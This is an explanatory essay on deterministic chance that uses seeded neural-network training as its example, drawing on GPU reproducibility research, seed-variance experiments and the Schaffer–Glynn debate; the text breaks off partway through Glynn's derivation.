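# Deterministic chance and explaining what a seeded training run learns

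## How a seed fixes a training run, and the question this raises

A deterministic chance is an objective probability, above 0 and below 1, of an event that the past and the laws of nature already determine. Philosophers disagree about whether such chances exist. Their usual examples are coins and roulette wheels. The way a coin is thrown and what it meets on the way down determine how it lands. People who accept this still give heads a probability of one half, and many of them think that this probability reflects something about the coin as well as their own ignorance.

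The training of neural networks, the models behind today's AI systems, is a newer and in some ways cleaner example. Training uses huge quantities of random numbers, but a program computes them by a fixed rule from one starting number, the seed. With the same seed, software and hardware, the whole process can be identical every time, down to the last binary digit. Researchers still talk about training much as they would about a lottery. They write that a network "happened to" learn one method of solving a task when it might have learned another, and they assign a probability to each.

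This way of talking raises two questions. The first is whether "30%" can be an objective fact about a process whose result the seed already determines, or whether it only measures what the speaker doesn't know. The second is whether saying that a network happened to learn this method explains anything. Philosophers of science were debating both long before anyone trained a large network, using coins, gases and radioactive atoms as examples. For a trained network, the answers depend on what the seed does and doesn't fix, and on how much a very small difference can change the result.

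### Where random numbers enter training

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, which counts as small. Training sets the weights. The program starts from arbitrary values, runs a small batch of examples through the formula, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which changing each weight would lower the loss (the gradient), and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with batch after batch for thousands of steps. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

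Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the sources of randomness in training. The starting weights are drawn at random because, if they were all equal, the units in a layer would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. The program shuffles the training examples, which determines which of them share a batch and when each batch comes. With images, it often flips or crops each picture at random. Many researchers also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The last source is low-level operations in the hardware's software libraries, which can vary slightly from one execution to the next and, unlike the other sources, are not controlled by any seed.

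Researchers sometimes give these sources separate seeds. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct simulated magnets, setting the starting weights with one seed and the order of the data with another so that they could vary either alone. *Determinism and reproducibility*, from the chip maker AMD, describes software in which one master seed controls both and defaults to 1234. A pair of seeds is equivalent to one longer number, so the seed is the number, whether in one part or several, from which a program computes all the "random" numbers used in training. The recipe is everything else that a researcher specifies: the data, the architecture of the network, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights) and the settings. A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed, and it produces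 one trained network.

### A generator small enough to check by hand

The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic rule that turns a seed into a long sequence that looks random. A toy version fits on one line:

next = (5 × current + 3) mod 16

The rule is to multiply the current number by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder. With 7 as the seed, 5 times 7 plus 3 is 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. From 6 we get 33, which leaves 1. From 1 we get 8, and from 8 we get 43, which leaves 11. The full sequence is 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, and then it repeats because it has returned to the seed.

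These numbers would be enough for a very small network. Dividing each by 8 and subtracting 1 gives four starting weights between −1 and 1: −0.25, −0.875, 0 and 0.375. For dropout, each unit whose number is below 8 is switched off, so the first two units go off and the next two stay on. A different seed gives different weights and switches off different units. Seed 2, for instance, gives the numbers 13, 4, 7 and 6.

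Over a full cycle, every number from 0 to 15 turns up exactly once, so exactly half are below 8, as one would want from a fair coin. But odd and even numbers always alternate, so anyone who notices this can predict whether the next number will be odd. The generators researchers use have far longer cycles and pass statistical tests for such patterns. They still raise the same philosophical problem as the toy generator, because given the rule and the seed, no number in the sequence could have been different.

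The seed comes from outside the generator. A person types in a number such as 0 or 42, works through the numbers from 1 to 1,000, or has the program read the clock.

### The final weights as a function

All this amounts to a function with four inputs:

final weights = F(recipe, seed, software, hardware)

Nobody can write F in a form much shorter than the training program itself, and in practice, finding its value for a new seed requires running the training.

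*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes the same idea one step at a time. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, ξᵢ everything random that happens at step i, and T a single training step. Then θ₁ = T(θ₀; ξ₁), θ₂ = T(θ₁; ξ₂), and so on to the final weights. The seed determines θ₀ and nearly everything in the ξ's, namely the batches, the crops and the dropped units, but not the randomness that comes from the hardware. Without hardware randomness, a run is bitwise repeatable, meaning that anyone who runs it again with the same seed gets exactly the same weights.

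Researchers have achieved this at several scales. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of networks with identical seeds and deterministic settings, and confirmed that the two networks in each pair were identical. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, repeated a training run of an 8-billion-weight language model on two GPUs, the parallel processors that do most AI computing, and the repeat matched bit for bit. At the largest scale, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, has a training system that is deterministic from end to end.

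### When the same seed gives different weights

Making a seeded run repeat exactly takes some effort because of how computers add. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. None of these decimals has an exact binary form. The sum of 0.1 and 0.2 rounds to slightly more than 0.3, whereas the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding a millionth to a hundred million and then subtracting the hundred million gives 0, because the millionth is lost in rounding. Subtracting the hundred million from itself before adding the millionth gives a millionth.

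A training step computes sums with very many terms. A GPU splits each sum among many small processing units, and in the fastest versions of the code, each unit adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the units finish depends on small timing differences that the program does not control, so the order of the additions varies from run to run, and so do the last digits of the total. Qiang and colleagues trace this effect in attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, and in particular in its backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients. Making the units wait and add their shares in a set order removes the variation.

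Parallel hardware can produce exactly repeatable results. A short test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, and every result is identical to the last bit. Only some operations are nondeterministic. PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, has four implementations of attention. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), all four are deterministic in the forward pass, which computes the outputs, but three are nondeterministic by default in the backward pass. The same page describes another source of variation. When a program runs a convolution (a standard operation in image networks) of a new size, the library can time several algorithms and keep the fastest. Timings are noisy, so a second run on the same machine may use a different algorithm.

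The discussion so far concerns one machine. Rhyner and colleagues spread an otherwise identical run over four GPUs instead of two, and the results changed because the sums were split at different points. With a coarse 4-bit number format, 18 times as many of the model's output tokens (words and pieces of words) changed as with a 16-bit one. PyTorch's developers don't guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, and they warn that a CPU and a GPU may produce different results even with identical seeds. AMD tells its users to keep the same library versions, number of GPUs and division of work among them.

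Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Determinism, as engineers use the word, means getting the same result every time on the same machine. Reproducibility means getting the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware, and the deterministic mode of a standard library does not provide it. They give the seed as an example. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own generator, so the same seed produces three different sequences. "Seed 17" therefore specifies particular random numbers only when the generator and machine are also given. For OPEN-1B, the developers used a generator that computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, whatever the hardware. They also made the order of the training data depend only on the seed and the lists of data files, so that a cluster and a single laptop process the same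 texts in the same order.

A run can fail to repeat and still be deterministic in the physicist's sense. The order in which the parts of a GPU finish depends on memory traffic, clock speeds and whatever else the machine is doing, and these may settle the order as firmly as the throw settles how a coin lands. Failure to repeat shows only that the four inputs of F, as people normally describe them, leave out some of the causes. Deterministic mode makes those extra causes irrelevant. This makes a seeded run a convenient case for philosophers, because two runs of one recipe then differ only in their seeds, which are numbers anyone can write down.

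### What repeatability costs

Making processing units wait their turn takes time. How much time depends on what has to match what.

| What has to match | How engineers get it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat on the same machines, with the work divided in the same way | A set order of additions; no choice of algorithm by timing | 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, in the comparison by Rhyner and colleagues; up to 37.9% of throughput in the attention backward pass, according to Qiang and colleagues |
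| Runs on different numbers of GPUs, or on GPUs from different makers | Sums with no rounding until the end | 11.8–60.5% more time per step for large inputs, as Rhyner and colleagues measured on their own method |
| Runs on anything from a cluster to a laptop | One order, one rounding convention and one random sequence everywhere | About 5 times the cost of optimized PyTorch, as Donaghy and colleagues found |

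Other reported slowdowns are similar to those in the first two rows. Summers and Dinneen found that determinism slows cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, by about 15%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that matrix multiplication loses about 20% of its speed when the order of additions never depends on the batch size. Some of the slowdown comes from inefficient scheduling, which engineers can fix. Qiang and colleagues made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast by changing the order in which the units take up their work.

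Developers differ on whether to make training runs bitwise repeatable. Qiang and colleagues, who include engineers at ByteDance, describe bitwise identical training as increasingly standard in industry. AMD recommends its deterministic mode for debugging and validation but advises against it for production runs. AMD's documentation also describes an attempt to make a small version of DeepSeek-V4 repeatable in AMD's own software. The two official switches were not enough, because two pieces of the model's custom code still produced different bits from run to run, and the configuration that worked handles only short texts. So many real training runs are not bitwise repeatable as they stand.

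This matters less for the question about chance than one might expect. Researchers who compare hundreds of seeds mostly work with small networks, for which deterministic mode is practical, and the differences between seeds remain when it is on. Summers and Dinneen used it to train 100 networks that differed only in the seed for their starting weights, and the networks still varied in accuracy.

### How far a tiny change carries a run

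Rounding differences would be harmless if training smoothed them out. Early on, at least, it does the reverse.

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Then they trained it again with every source of randomness set as before, but changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. A change of that size turns −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After one epoch the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. The gap was 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three, with one network at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. By the end of training their accuracy was almost equal again, at 90.12% and 90.0%. But networks with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in other ways. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times, changing a different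 weight each time, the resulting networks varied about as much as networks with entirely different starting weights.

Kwok and colleagues tested when in training this sensitivity is greatest. They trained a 20-layer network on the same photographs up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both to the end with the same batches and everything else identical. They then compared the two networks by measuring the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line from one final set of weights to the other. A barrier means that the networks have ended up in different valleys of the loss rather than the same one. At the very start of training, changing one weight out of about a million was enough to produce a barrier, even when the change was well below the noise that the hardware adds by itself. The same changes made just 0.5% of the way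 through training produced much smaller barriers. After the halfway point, only very large changes, a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A wider and shallower network with a gentler start to training was less sensitive, but Kwok and colleagues found no setting that removed the barriers altogether.

The two experiments seem to disagree about timing, but both results can be true. Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before letting the random draws differ, and they found almost as much variation at the end as when the draws differed from the start. They let the draws differ for all 450 remaining epochs and measured the spread in accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues gave a single push and measured barriers. A run soon becomes hard to move into another valley with one small push, but hundreds of epochs of different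 batches can still change where it ends up.

"Butterfly effect" is a fair name for the early phase, although the match with textbook chaos is incomplete. In textbook chaos a small difference grows exponentially, and Kwok and colleagues looked for such growth in the distance between their networks and did not find it. The barrier between two networks shows that they are different solutions, and relabelling the units of one to match the other did not remove it. However, the barrier does not show that the networks solve the task by different methods. Finding out whether seeds produce differences of that sort requires looking inside the networks.

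The experiments do show why nobody predicts the outcome from the seed. The seed determines the result, but neighbouring seeds share nothing that training would preserve, and a change far smaller than the step from one seed to the next can lead a run to a different result.

### Determinism, frequency, credence and chance

Four terms need separating, and the toy generator is enough to separate them.

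A process is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws or rules it follows, allows only one future. The generator is deterministic; for example, 6 always follows 7. A frequency is the share of cases in an actual collection that have a given feature. Over a full cycle of the generator, the frequency of numbers below 8 is 8 in 16. A credence is a person's degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the rule and the seed should have a credence of 1 that the first number is below 8, while someone who knows only the rule might reasonably have a credence of one half.

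A chance is an objective probability of a single event, one that does not depend on what anyone knows. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom can have a chance of one half of decaying within the hour, and this would be a fact about the atom even if there were no people. Does the event "the first number from this generator is below 8" also have a chance of one half, in addition to its frequency in the cycle and the credence of an uninformed person? With the seed at 7, it seems not to, since the first number is 6 and could not have been anything else. But the same reasoning implies that coin tosses in a deterministic world have no chances either, a conclusion many philosophers reject.

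### Recipe R and its thousand seeds

An invented example, with made-up numbers, helps separate the issues. Researchers have a recipe, R, for training a small network on a task that it can solve with either of two internal algorithms, A and B. Both fit the training data perfectly. The researchers run R with 1,000 seeds, inspect each trained network, and find that 300 runs learned A and 700 learned B. They also try R′, which is R without weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Under R′, 50 runs in 1,000 learn A. The run with seed 17 under R learned A. All runs take place on one machine in deterministic mode, so each is bitwise repeatable.

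The frequency of A among the 1,000 runs of R is exactly 30%. A typical program accepts billions of seeds, and the frequency of A among all of them is also a definite number, though nobody will ever count it. If the 1,000 seeds are a fair sample, that number is probably within about three percentage points of 30%. But if seed 17 is run a thousand more times, the frequency of A among those runs will be 100%. Credences also vary, depending on what a person knows. A colleague who knows only that a network came from recipe R might have a credence of 0.3 that it uses A, while someone who has examined the network from seed 17 is certain that it does. Philosophers of chance disagree about whether the 30% is also a chance, something true of seed 17's run before anyone carried it out.

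Suppose someone on the team wants an explanation. Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum, and the example contains at least three such facts.

The run with seed 17 learned A. The team could give a complete causal account of this single event by printing every weight after every step, from the first random draw to the last update. The printout would be enormous, but the outcome would follow from it, and it would contain no probabilities.

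"Why did seed 17's run learn A rather than B?" is a contrastive question, and fewer facts can answer it than can answer "Why did it learn A?" The training data and architecture help explain how the run arrived at A. But the 700 runs that learned B had the same data and architecture, so these can't explain why this run learned A instead. An answer has to cite something that sets seed 17's run apart from those 700, perhaps some feature of its starting weights.

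The team can also ask why about 30% of the runs of R learn A. Seed 17 has almost no effect on that rate, since the count would only have dropped from 300 to 299 if its run had learned B. Weight decay has a large effect, since the rate falls to 5% without it. But the team cannot simply use weight decay to explain the contrast as well, because it was on in every run of R, including the 700 that learned B.

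## What changes when only the seed changes

Recipe R is made up, but several groups have run real experiments with the same design. How much the resulting networks differ depends on what the researchers measure. Runs of one recipe usually look interchangeable on data like the training data, but they can fall into separate groups that behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### What stays the same

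*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained in pools of 100. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another only the order of the data, in another only the dropout, and in the last all three. For networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 32, the mean accuracy was between 86.6% and 86.8% in every pool, and the standard deviation within a pool was at most 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy varied more on a smaller dataset of spoken letters, where the standard deviation was 1.6 points when the starting weights changed and 0.9 when only the dropout did.

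Networks with similar accuracy still gave different answers on particular inputs. Even when two networks gave the same answer, standard methods for scoring the importance of each input feature could highlight different features. Apicella and colleagues caution that differences in these scores don't prove that the networks work differently inside.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 3 million weights four times, using different starting weights and data orders. For many samples of text, they measured how each of the model's 16 attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) contributed to predicting the next token. They then drew a map that places samples close together if they involve the heads in similar ways. In all four runs, the same kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces, tended to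 occupy the same parts of the map. The map also developed in much the same way during training, though some details differed.

### Runs that fall into two clusters

Seeds matter more when the test goes beyond the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task learnable, the input included hints marking each digit's position, and the networks wrote their answers backwards. The researchers trained 200 networks at each model size on addition and 250 at each size on a second task, counting from one number to another, with lengths of up to 30 in training and 60 in the test.

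At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low. The scoring might have created this gap, since an answer with a single wrong digit counts as completely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a graded measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and still found the clusters.

Each model size is a separate recipe, and the share of successful runs changes from one to the next. On the addition task, none of the smallest networks did well on longer sums in any run. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. After that, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size. At some point successes became more common than failures, and the most common result jumped from low to high. Researchers who train only one network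 per size may see that jump and conclude that an ability emerged suddenly, even though the share of successful runs rose only gradually.

On the counting task, wider networks succeeded less often within a certain range of widths, although the successful ones kept getting better. With some recipes, the seed doesn't affect whether the network succeeds. Every one-layer network failed at counting to the longer lengths, whatever its width and seed, despite near-perfect accuracy on lengths it had trained on.

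Zhao and colleagues also plotted accuracy against network size for individual seeds on the counting task. Accuracy jumps suddenly with seed 93 and rises fairly steadily with seed 205. A seed makes a particular difference only within a given recipe, because the starting weights it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one. The jump therefore doesn't make 93 a "breakthrough seed".

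Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a model with half a billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. Then they trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

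When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0% on the test. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% because those models failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. Zhao and colleagues checked the split with a dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test gave p < 0.001 for the models' loss on the questions, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The loss on the training text had one smooth peak.

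This is good evidence that the seed can determine whether a model acquires a skill, but the skill is modest. Much of the difference between the clusters is whether a model has learned to answer with one of the four options. The 80 runs also started with most of their weights in common, so they are weak evidence of how much 80 full training runs would differ. The split also depends on the setup, since a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the same 10% mixture, consistently scored around or above the guessing level.

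### Three rules for brackets

A cluster of low scores shows that some runs ended up different, but not what those networks compute. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false, a task in which a network's answers reveal the rule it follows.

Two rules fit the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a network can reach perfect accuracy with either. For the test, Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting. A network labels all of these strings true if it follows the equal-count rule and false if it follows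 the nested rule.

Other networks labelled a test string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. The table shows how the three rules treat some short strings.

| String | Used in | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Training | False | False | True |
| `)))(` | Training | False | False | False |
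| `())(` | Test only | True | False | True |
| `))((` | Test only | True | False | False |

The first-symbol rule gets the second string wrong, so a network that used it on every string could not have reached the 99% accuracy that all 270 achieved on strings like those in training. These networks must handle familiar strings in some other way. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that the networks later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

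The 270 runs cover 18 recipes, which combine one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay. Each recipe had 15 runs, one for each combination of five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data. The effect of the seed can therefore be separated from that of the recipe.

The recipe strongly affects which rule a network learns. No one-layer network learned the nested rule. Only 2% of two-layer networks leaned towards equal-count, while three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay favoured equal-count in networks with one or three layers and the nested rule in networks with two. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. Li and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to depth, width and weight decay alone, and it ranked a new network that followed the nested rule above one that didn't about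 95% of the time.

Even within a recipe, changing only the starting weights or only the data order often shifted accuracy on the test strings by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. The two changes had about equally large effects.

The one-layer networks come closest to the invented recipe R. Of the 30 trained without weight decay, 18 learned the first-symbol rule and 12 learned equal-count. All 60 trained with weight decay learned equal-count. As in recipe R, weight decay helps explain the difference between the two groups, but not why a particular network among the 30 learned the first-symbol rule.

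Real runs are also less clear-cut than those of recipe R, each of which learned exactly A or B. Only 28 of the 270 networks agreed with the nested rule on at least 90% of the test strings, and only three agreed with it on all of them. Some of the others, especially three-layer networks, matched none of the three rules closely.

The division is cleaner in a task about English grammar. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Li and colleagues examined 79 six-layer transformers that were trained with the same recipe and differed essentially only in their seeds. The training questions fitted both rules. All 79 networks were perfect on sentences like those in training,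 but on sentences where the rules disagree they formed two clusters, one for each rule.

Zhao and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Li's, used the same task with 80 seeds per recipe and varied the other sentences in the training data. Some of these sentences had a clause in the middle, which favours the grammatical rule. When they made up 10% of the relevant data, some runs scored 0% on the deciding test and others scored 80–100%. Some runs learned the crude rule even when they made up all of it. When the share was 90%, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, but the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. The three-layer networks seem to have learned neither rule consistently, whatever their seed.

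### The Clock and the Pizza

The bracket rules give different answers to the same test strings. Researchers have also reported different algorithms in networks that all give the same answers, and these reports are harder to check. The best-known example concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two ways networks seemed to do this addition.

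The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1.

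In practice, a network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the highest. With w standing for 30°, the scores for a + b are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 10 + 3, the Clock scores the correct answer at cos 360°, which is 1, and its neighbours, 0 and 2, at 0.87 each. The Pizza multiplies all these scores by |cos 105°|, or about 0.26. The correct answer then gets 0.26 and its neighbours get 0.22, so it still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, and the Pizza scores every answer at 0. The networks had several circles, with the numbers in different orders, which compensated for this. In one Pizza network that worked with 59 numbers, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three together gave 91.4%.

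Even in 2023, the seed was only a small part of what explained which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues changed the recipe by varying how much a network could use attention, from not at all to fully. Networks with little attention mostly seemed to use the Pizza algorithm, and those with a lot mostly seemed to use the Clock. The point of change depended on the network's width, which is also part of the recipe.

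Two papers from 2025, which share most of their authors, dispute the division between the Clock and the Pizza. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact method combines remainders. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, for example, it uses the fact that their sum, 13, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders is 1, so the answer is 1. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the groups together single one out. Because the sets are only approximate, this works even when the modulus is 59, which is prime and so can't be split into smaller factors as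 12 can be split into 3 and 4. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can run the same search while storing their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that even the implementations are nearly the same. They studied hundreds of trained networks and re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer after attention, the published Clock network had the disc-shaped arrangement that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza. Its neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together, another supposed mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

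The mathematical argument assumes that each neuron responds to its inputs in a simple wave pattern, which measurements of first-layer neurons support well. But modular addition is a very special task, so the result doesn't show that seeds never lead to different algorithms on other tasks. The bracket and grammar networks can't all follow one rule, since they give opposite answers to the same questions.

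### How finely to tell algorithms apart

Suppose that A and B in recipe R were the Clock and the Pizza. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the question "Why did seed 17's run learn A rather than B?" wrongly assumes that A and B are different algorithms. The researchers' test would still have sorted 300 networks into one group and 700 into the other, and something about each network would explain its group, but this would explain only a difference in test results.

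Whether a run had an "A or B" outcome at all depends on how finely we distinguish algorithms. At the finest level, each distinct set of final weights counts as its own algorithm, and a frequency of 30% for any one of them would be very surprising. At the coarsest level, all networks that fit the training data count as the same algorithm, so its frequency is 100%. The interesting frequencies lie in between. Modular addition has at least two such intermediate levels. One is the abstract method, which all the networks seem to share, and another is the particular circles a network uses to carry it out, which can vary from run to run.

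Different behaviour on new inputs is the strongest evidence that two networks have learned different things. Anyone can present `))((` to both and see that one answers true and the other false. Identifying a difference that shows up only inside the networks requires a theory of how they work, which later research can overturn, as it may have done for the Clock.

But networks that behave alike can still work differently. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track faulty nesting, and found that networks with such heads nearly always followed the nested rule. About a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head. The heads didn't always help, either. Disabling attention patterns made networks with one type of head follow the rule less closely and networks with another type follow it more closely. "Learned the nested rule" thus covers several mechanisms, and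 someone interested in mechanisms would have to recount the runs using narrower categories.

The outcomes are still objective, because once researchers define A, seed 17's network either has it or doesn't. They have to define it before they count, and a good definition puts the boundary where few networks lie. Zhao and colleagues counted an addition run as a success if its accuracy was above 20%, and a counting run if its accuracy was above 50%. With two well-separated clusters, moving these thresholds a little would reclassify few runs. If the runs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the threshold would determine the share of successes.

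### From a count to a frequency

Once A has a definition, 300 runs in 1,000 give an estimate of how common A is among all the seeds that the program accepts. The usual formula for a 95% interval around an observed share p from n runs is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.3 and n is 1,000. The square root of 0.3 × 0.7/1,000 is about 0.0145, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.028, so the interval runs from about 27% to 33%. If the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of 1,000 seeds and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

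This calculation works even if no single run is a matter of chance. A pollster can estimate the share of left-handed people in a city although each person's handedness is already fixed, because the uncertainty comes from who ends up in the sample. Similarly, each seed may already determine its result, and the uncertainty comes from which seeds the researchers happened to try. The seeds do need to be chosen fairly. Using 1 to 1,000 is normally fine, since a good generator produces outputs for neighbouring seeds that are as different as those for any others, but dropping seeds that gave disappointing results would bias the estimate.

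Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. With 100 runs and the same observed share, the interval would be 21% to 39%. Apicella and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeatedly resampled their pools to estimate the share of networks within a set distance of the best accuracy. The typical standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.097 with 10 networks to 0.032 with 100. This is a factor of 3.0, close to the square root of 10 (about 3.2) expected from the formula.

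Many papers report three to five seeds. That may be enough to estimate average accuracy, which hardly varies, but it is far too few to estimate how often a kind of solution appears. If 30% of seeds lead to A, three runs will miss it 34% of the time, and five runs will miss it 17% of the time. Five runs that all learn B are weak evidence that A is rare, because even a recipe that produces A 45% of the time would give five B's about one time in twenty. If one of three runs learns A, the formula above is no longer reliable, and an exact calculation gives an interval for A's frequency from about 1% to 91%.

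The same arithmetic applies to the experiments in this section. The four language models that Wang and colleagues compared developed alike, but if one seed in ten led to a very different structure, four runs would miss it 66% of the time. Of the 30 one-layer networks, 18 learned the first-symbol rule, which gives an interval of about 42% to 78% for the underlying rate. Even that is probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent: they reused five seeds for starting weights and three for data order. For the larger Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues report 80 runs per mixture in their main text but only 20 in an appendix. If every run succeeds, 80 runs make a failure rate much above 4% unlikely, while 20 runs are still consistent with a rate of about 14%.

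Training with more seeds doesn't correct mistakes in sorting the networks. Suppose the test for A misclassifies 5% of each kind of network. If the true share of A networks were 27.8%, the observed share would be 30%, because the B networks mistaken for A outnumber the A networks the test misses. That error of 2.2 points is nearly as large as the interval's margin of 2.8.

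## Whether determinism rules out chance: Schaffer's argument and Glynn's reply

Karl Popper and David Lewis, who each developed an influential theory of chance, would have denied that seed 17's run had a 30% chance of learning A. Popper wrote in 1982 that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". In 1986 Lewis argued that a coin whose chance of heads is zero or one can't also have a 50% chance of heads, and he wrote that reconciling chance with determinism "can't be done". In *Deterministic Chance* (2010), Glynn quotes both remarks and objects that they need an argument, since physicists use probabilities to predict and explain even in deterministic theories.

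Many mathematical functions assign numbers between 0 and 1 to events and obey the rules of probability. In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer (2007) argues that what makes one of them chance is that it plays the role people expect chance to play. That role connects chance with credence, possibility, time, the intrinsic features of a set-up, the laws of nature and causation. He concludes that in a deterministic world, only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can play this role.

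### Three derivations

Glynn sets out the argument in detail, and we can apply it to the run with seed 17, assuming that the world is deterministic. H is a complete description of the world's history up to the moment just before the run starts, when the seed is already in the configuration file. It includes the state of every transistor in the machine. L is the laws of nature, and Ch(A) is the chance, at that moment, that the run learns algorithm A. The researchers would like to say that Ch(A) = 0.3.

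The derivation from credence uses Lewis's Principal Principle:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here C is the credence of a reasonable person, X is the statement that the chance of A is x, and E is any other admissible evidence the person has. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in the outcome only through what it reveals about the chance. Earlier tosses of a coin are admissible evidence about the next toss, because they matter only as signs of the coin's bias. A reliable report from the future is inadmissible. Lewis held that the whole of past history and all the laws are admissible, and that together they fix the chances. He could then shorten the principle:

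C(A | H and L) = Ch(A)

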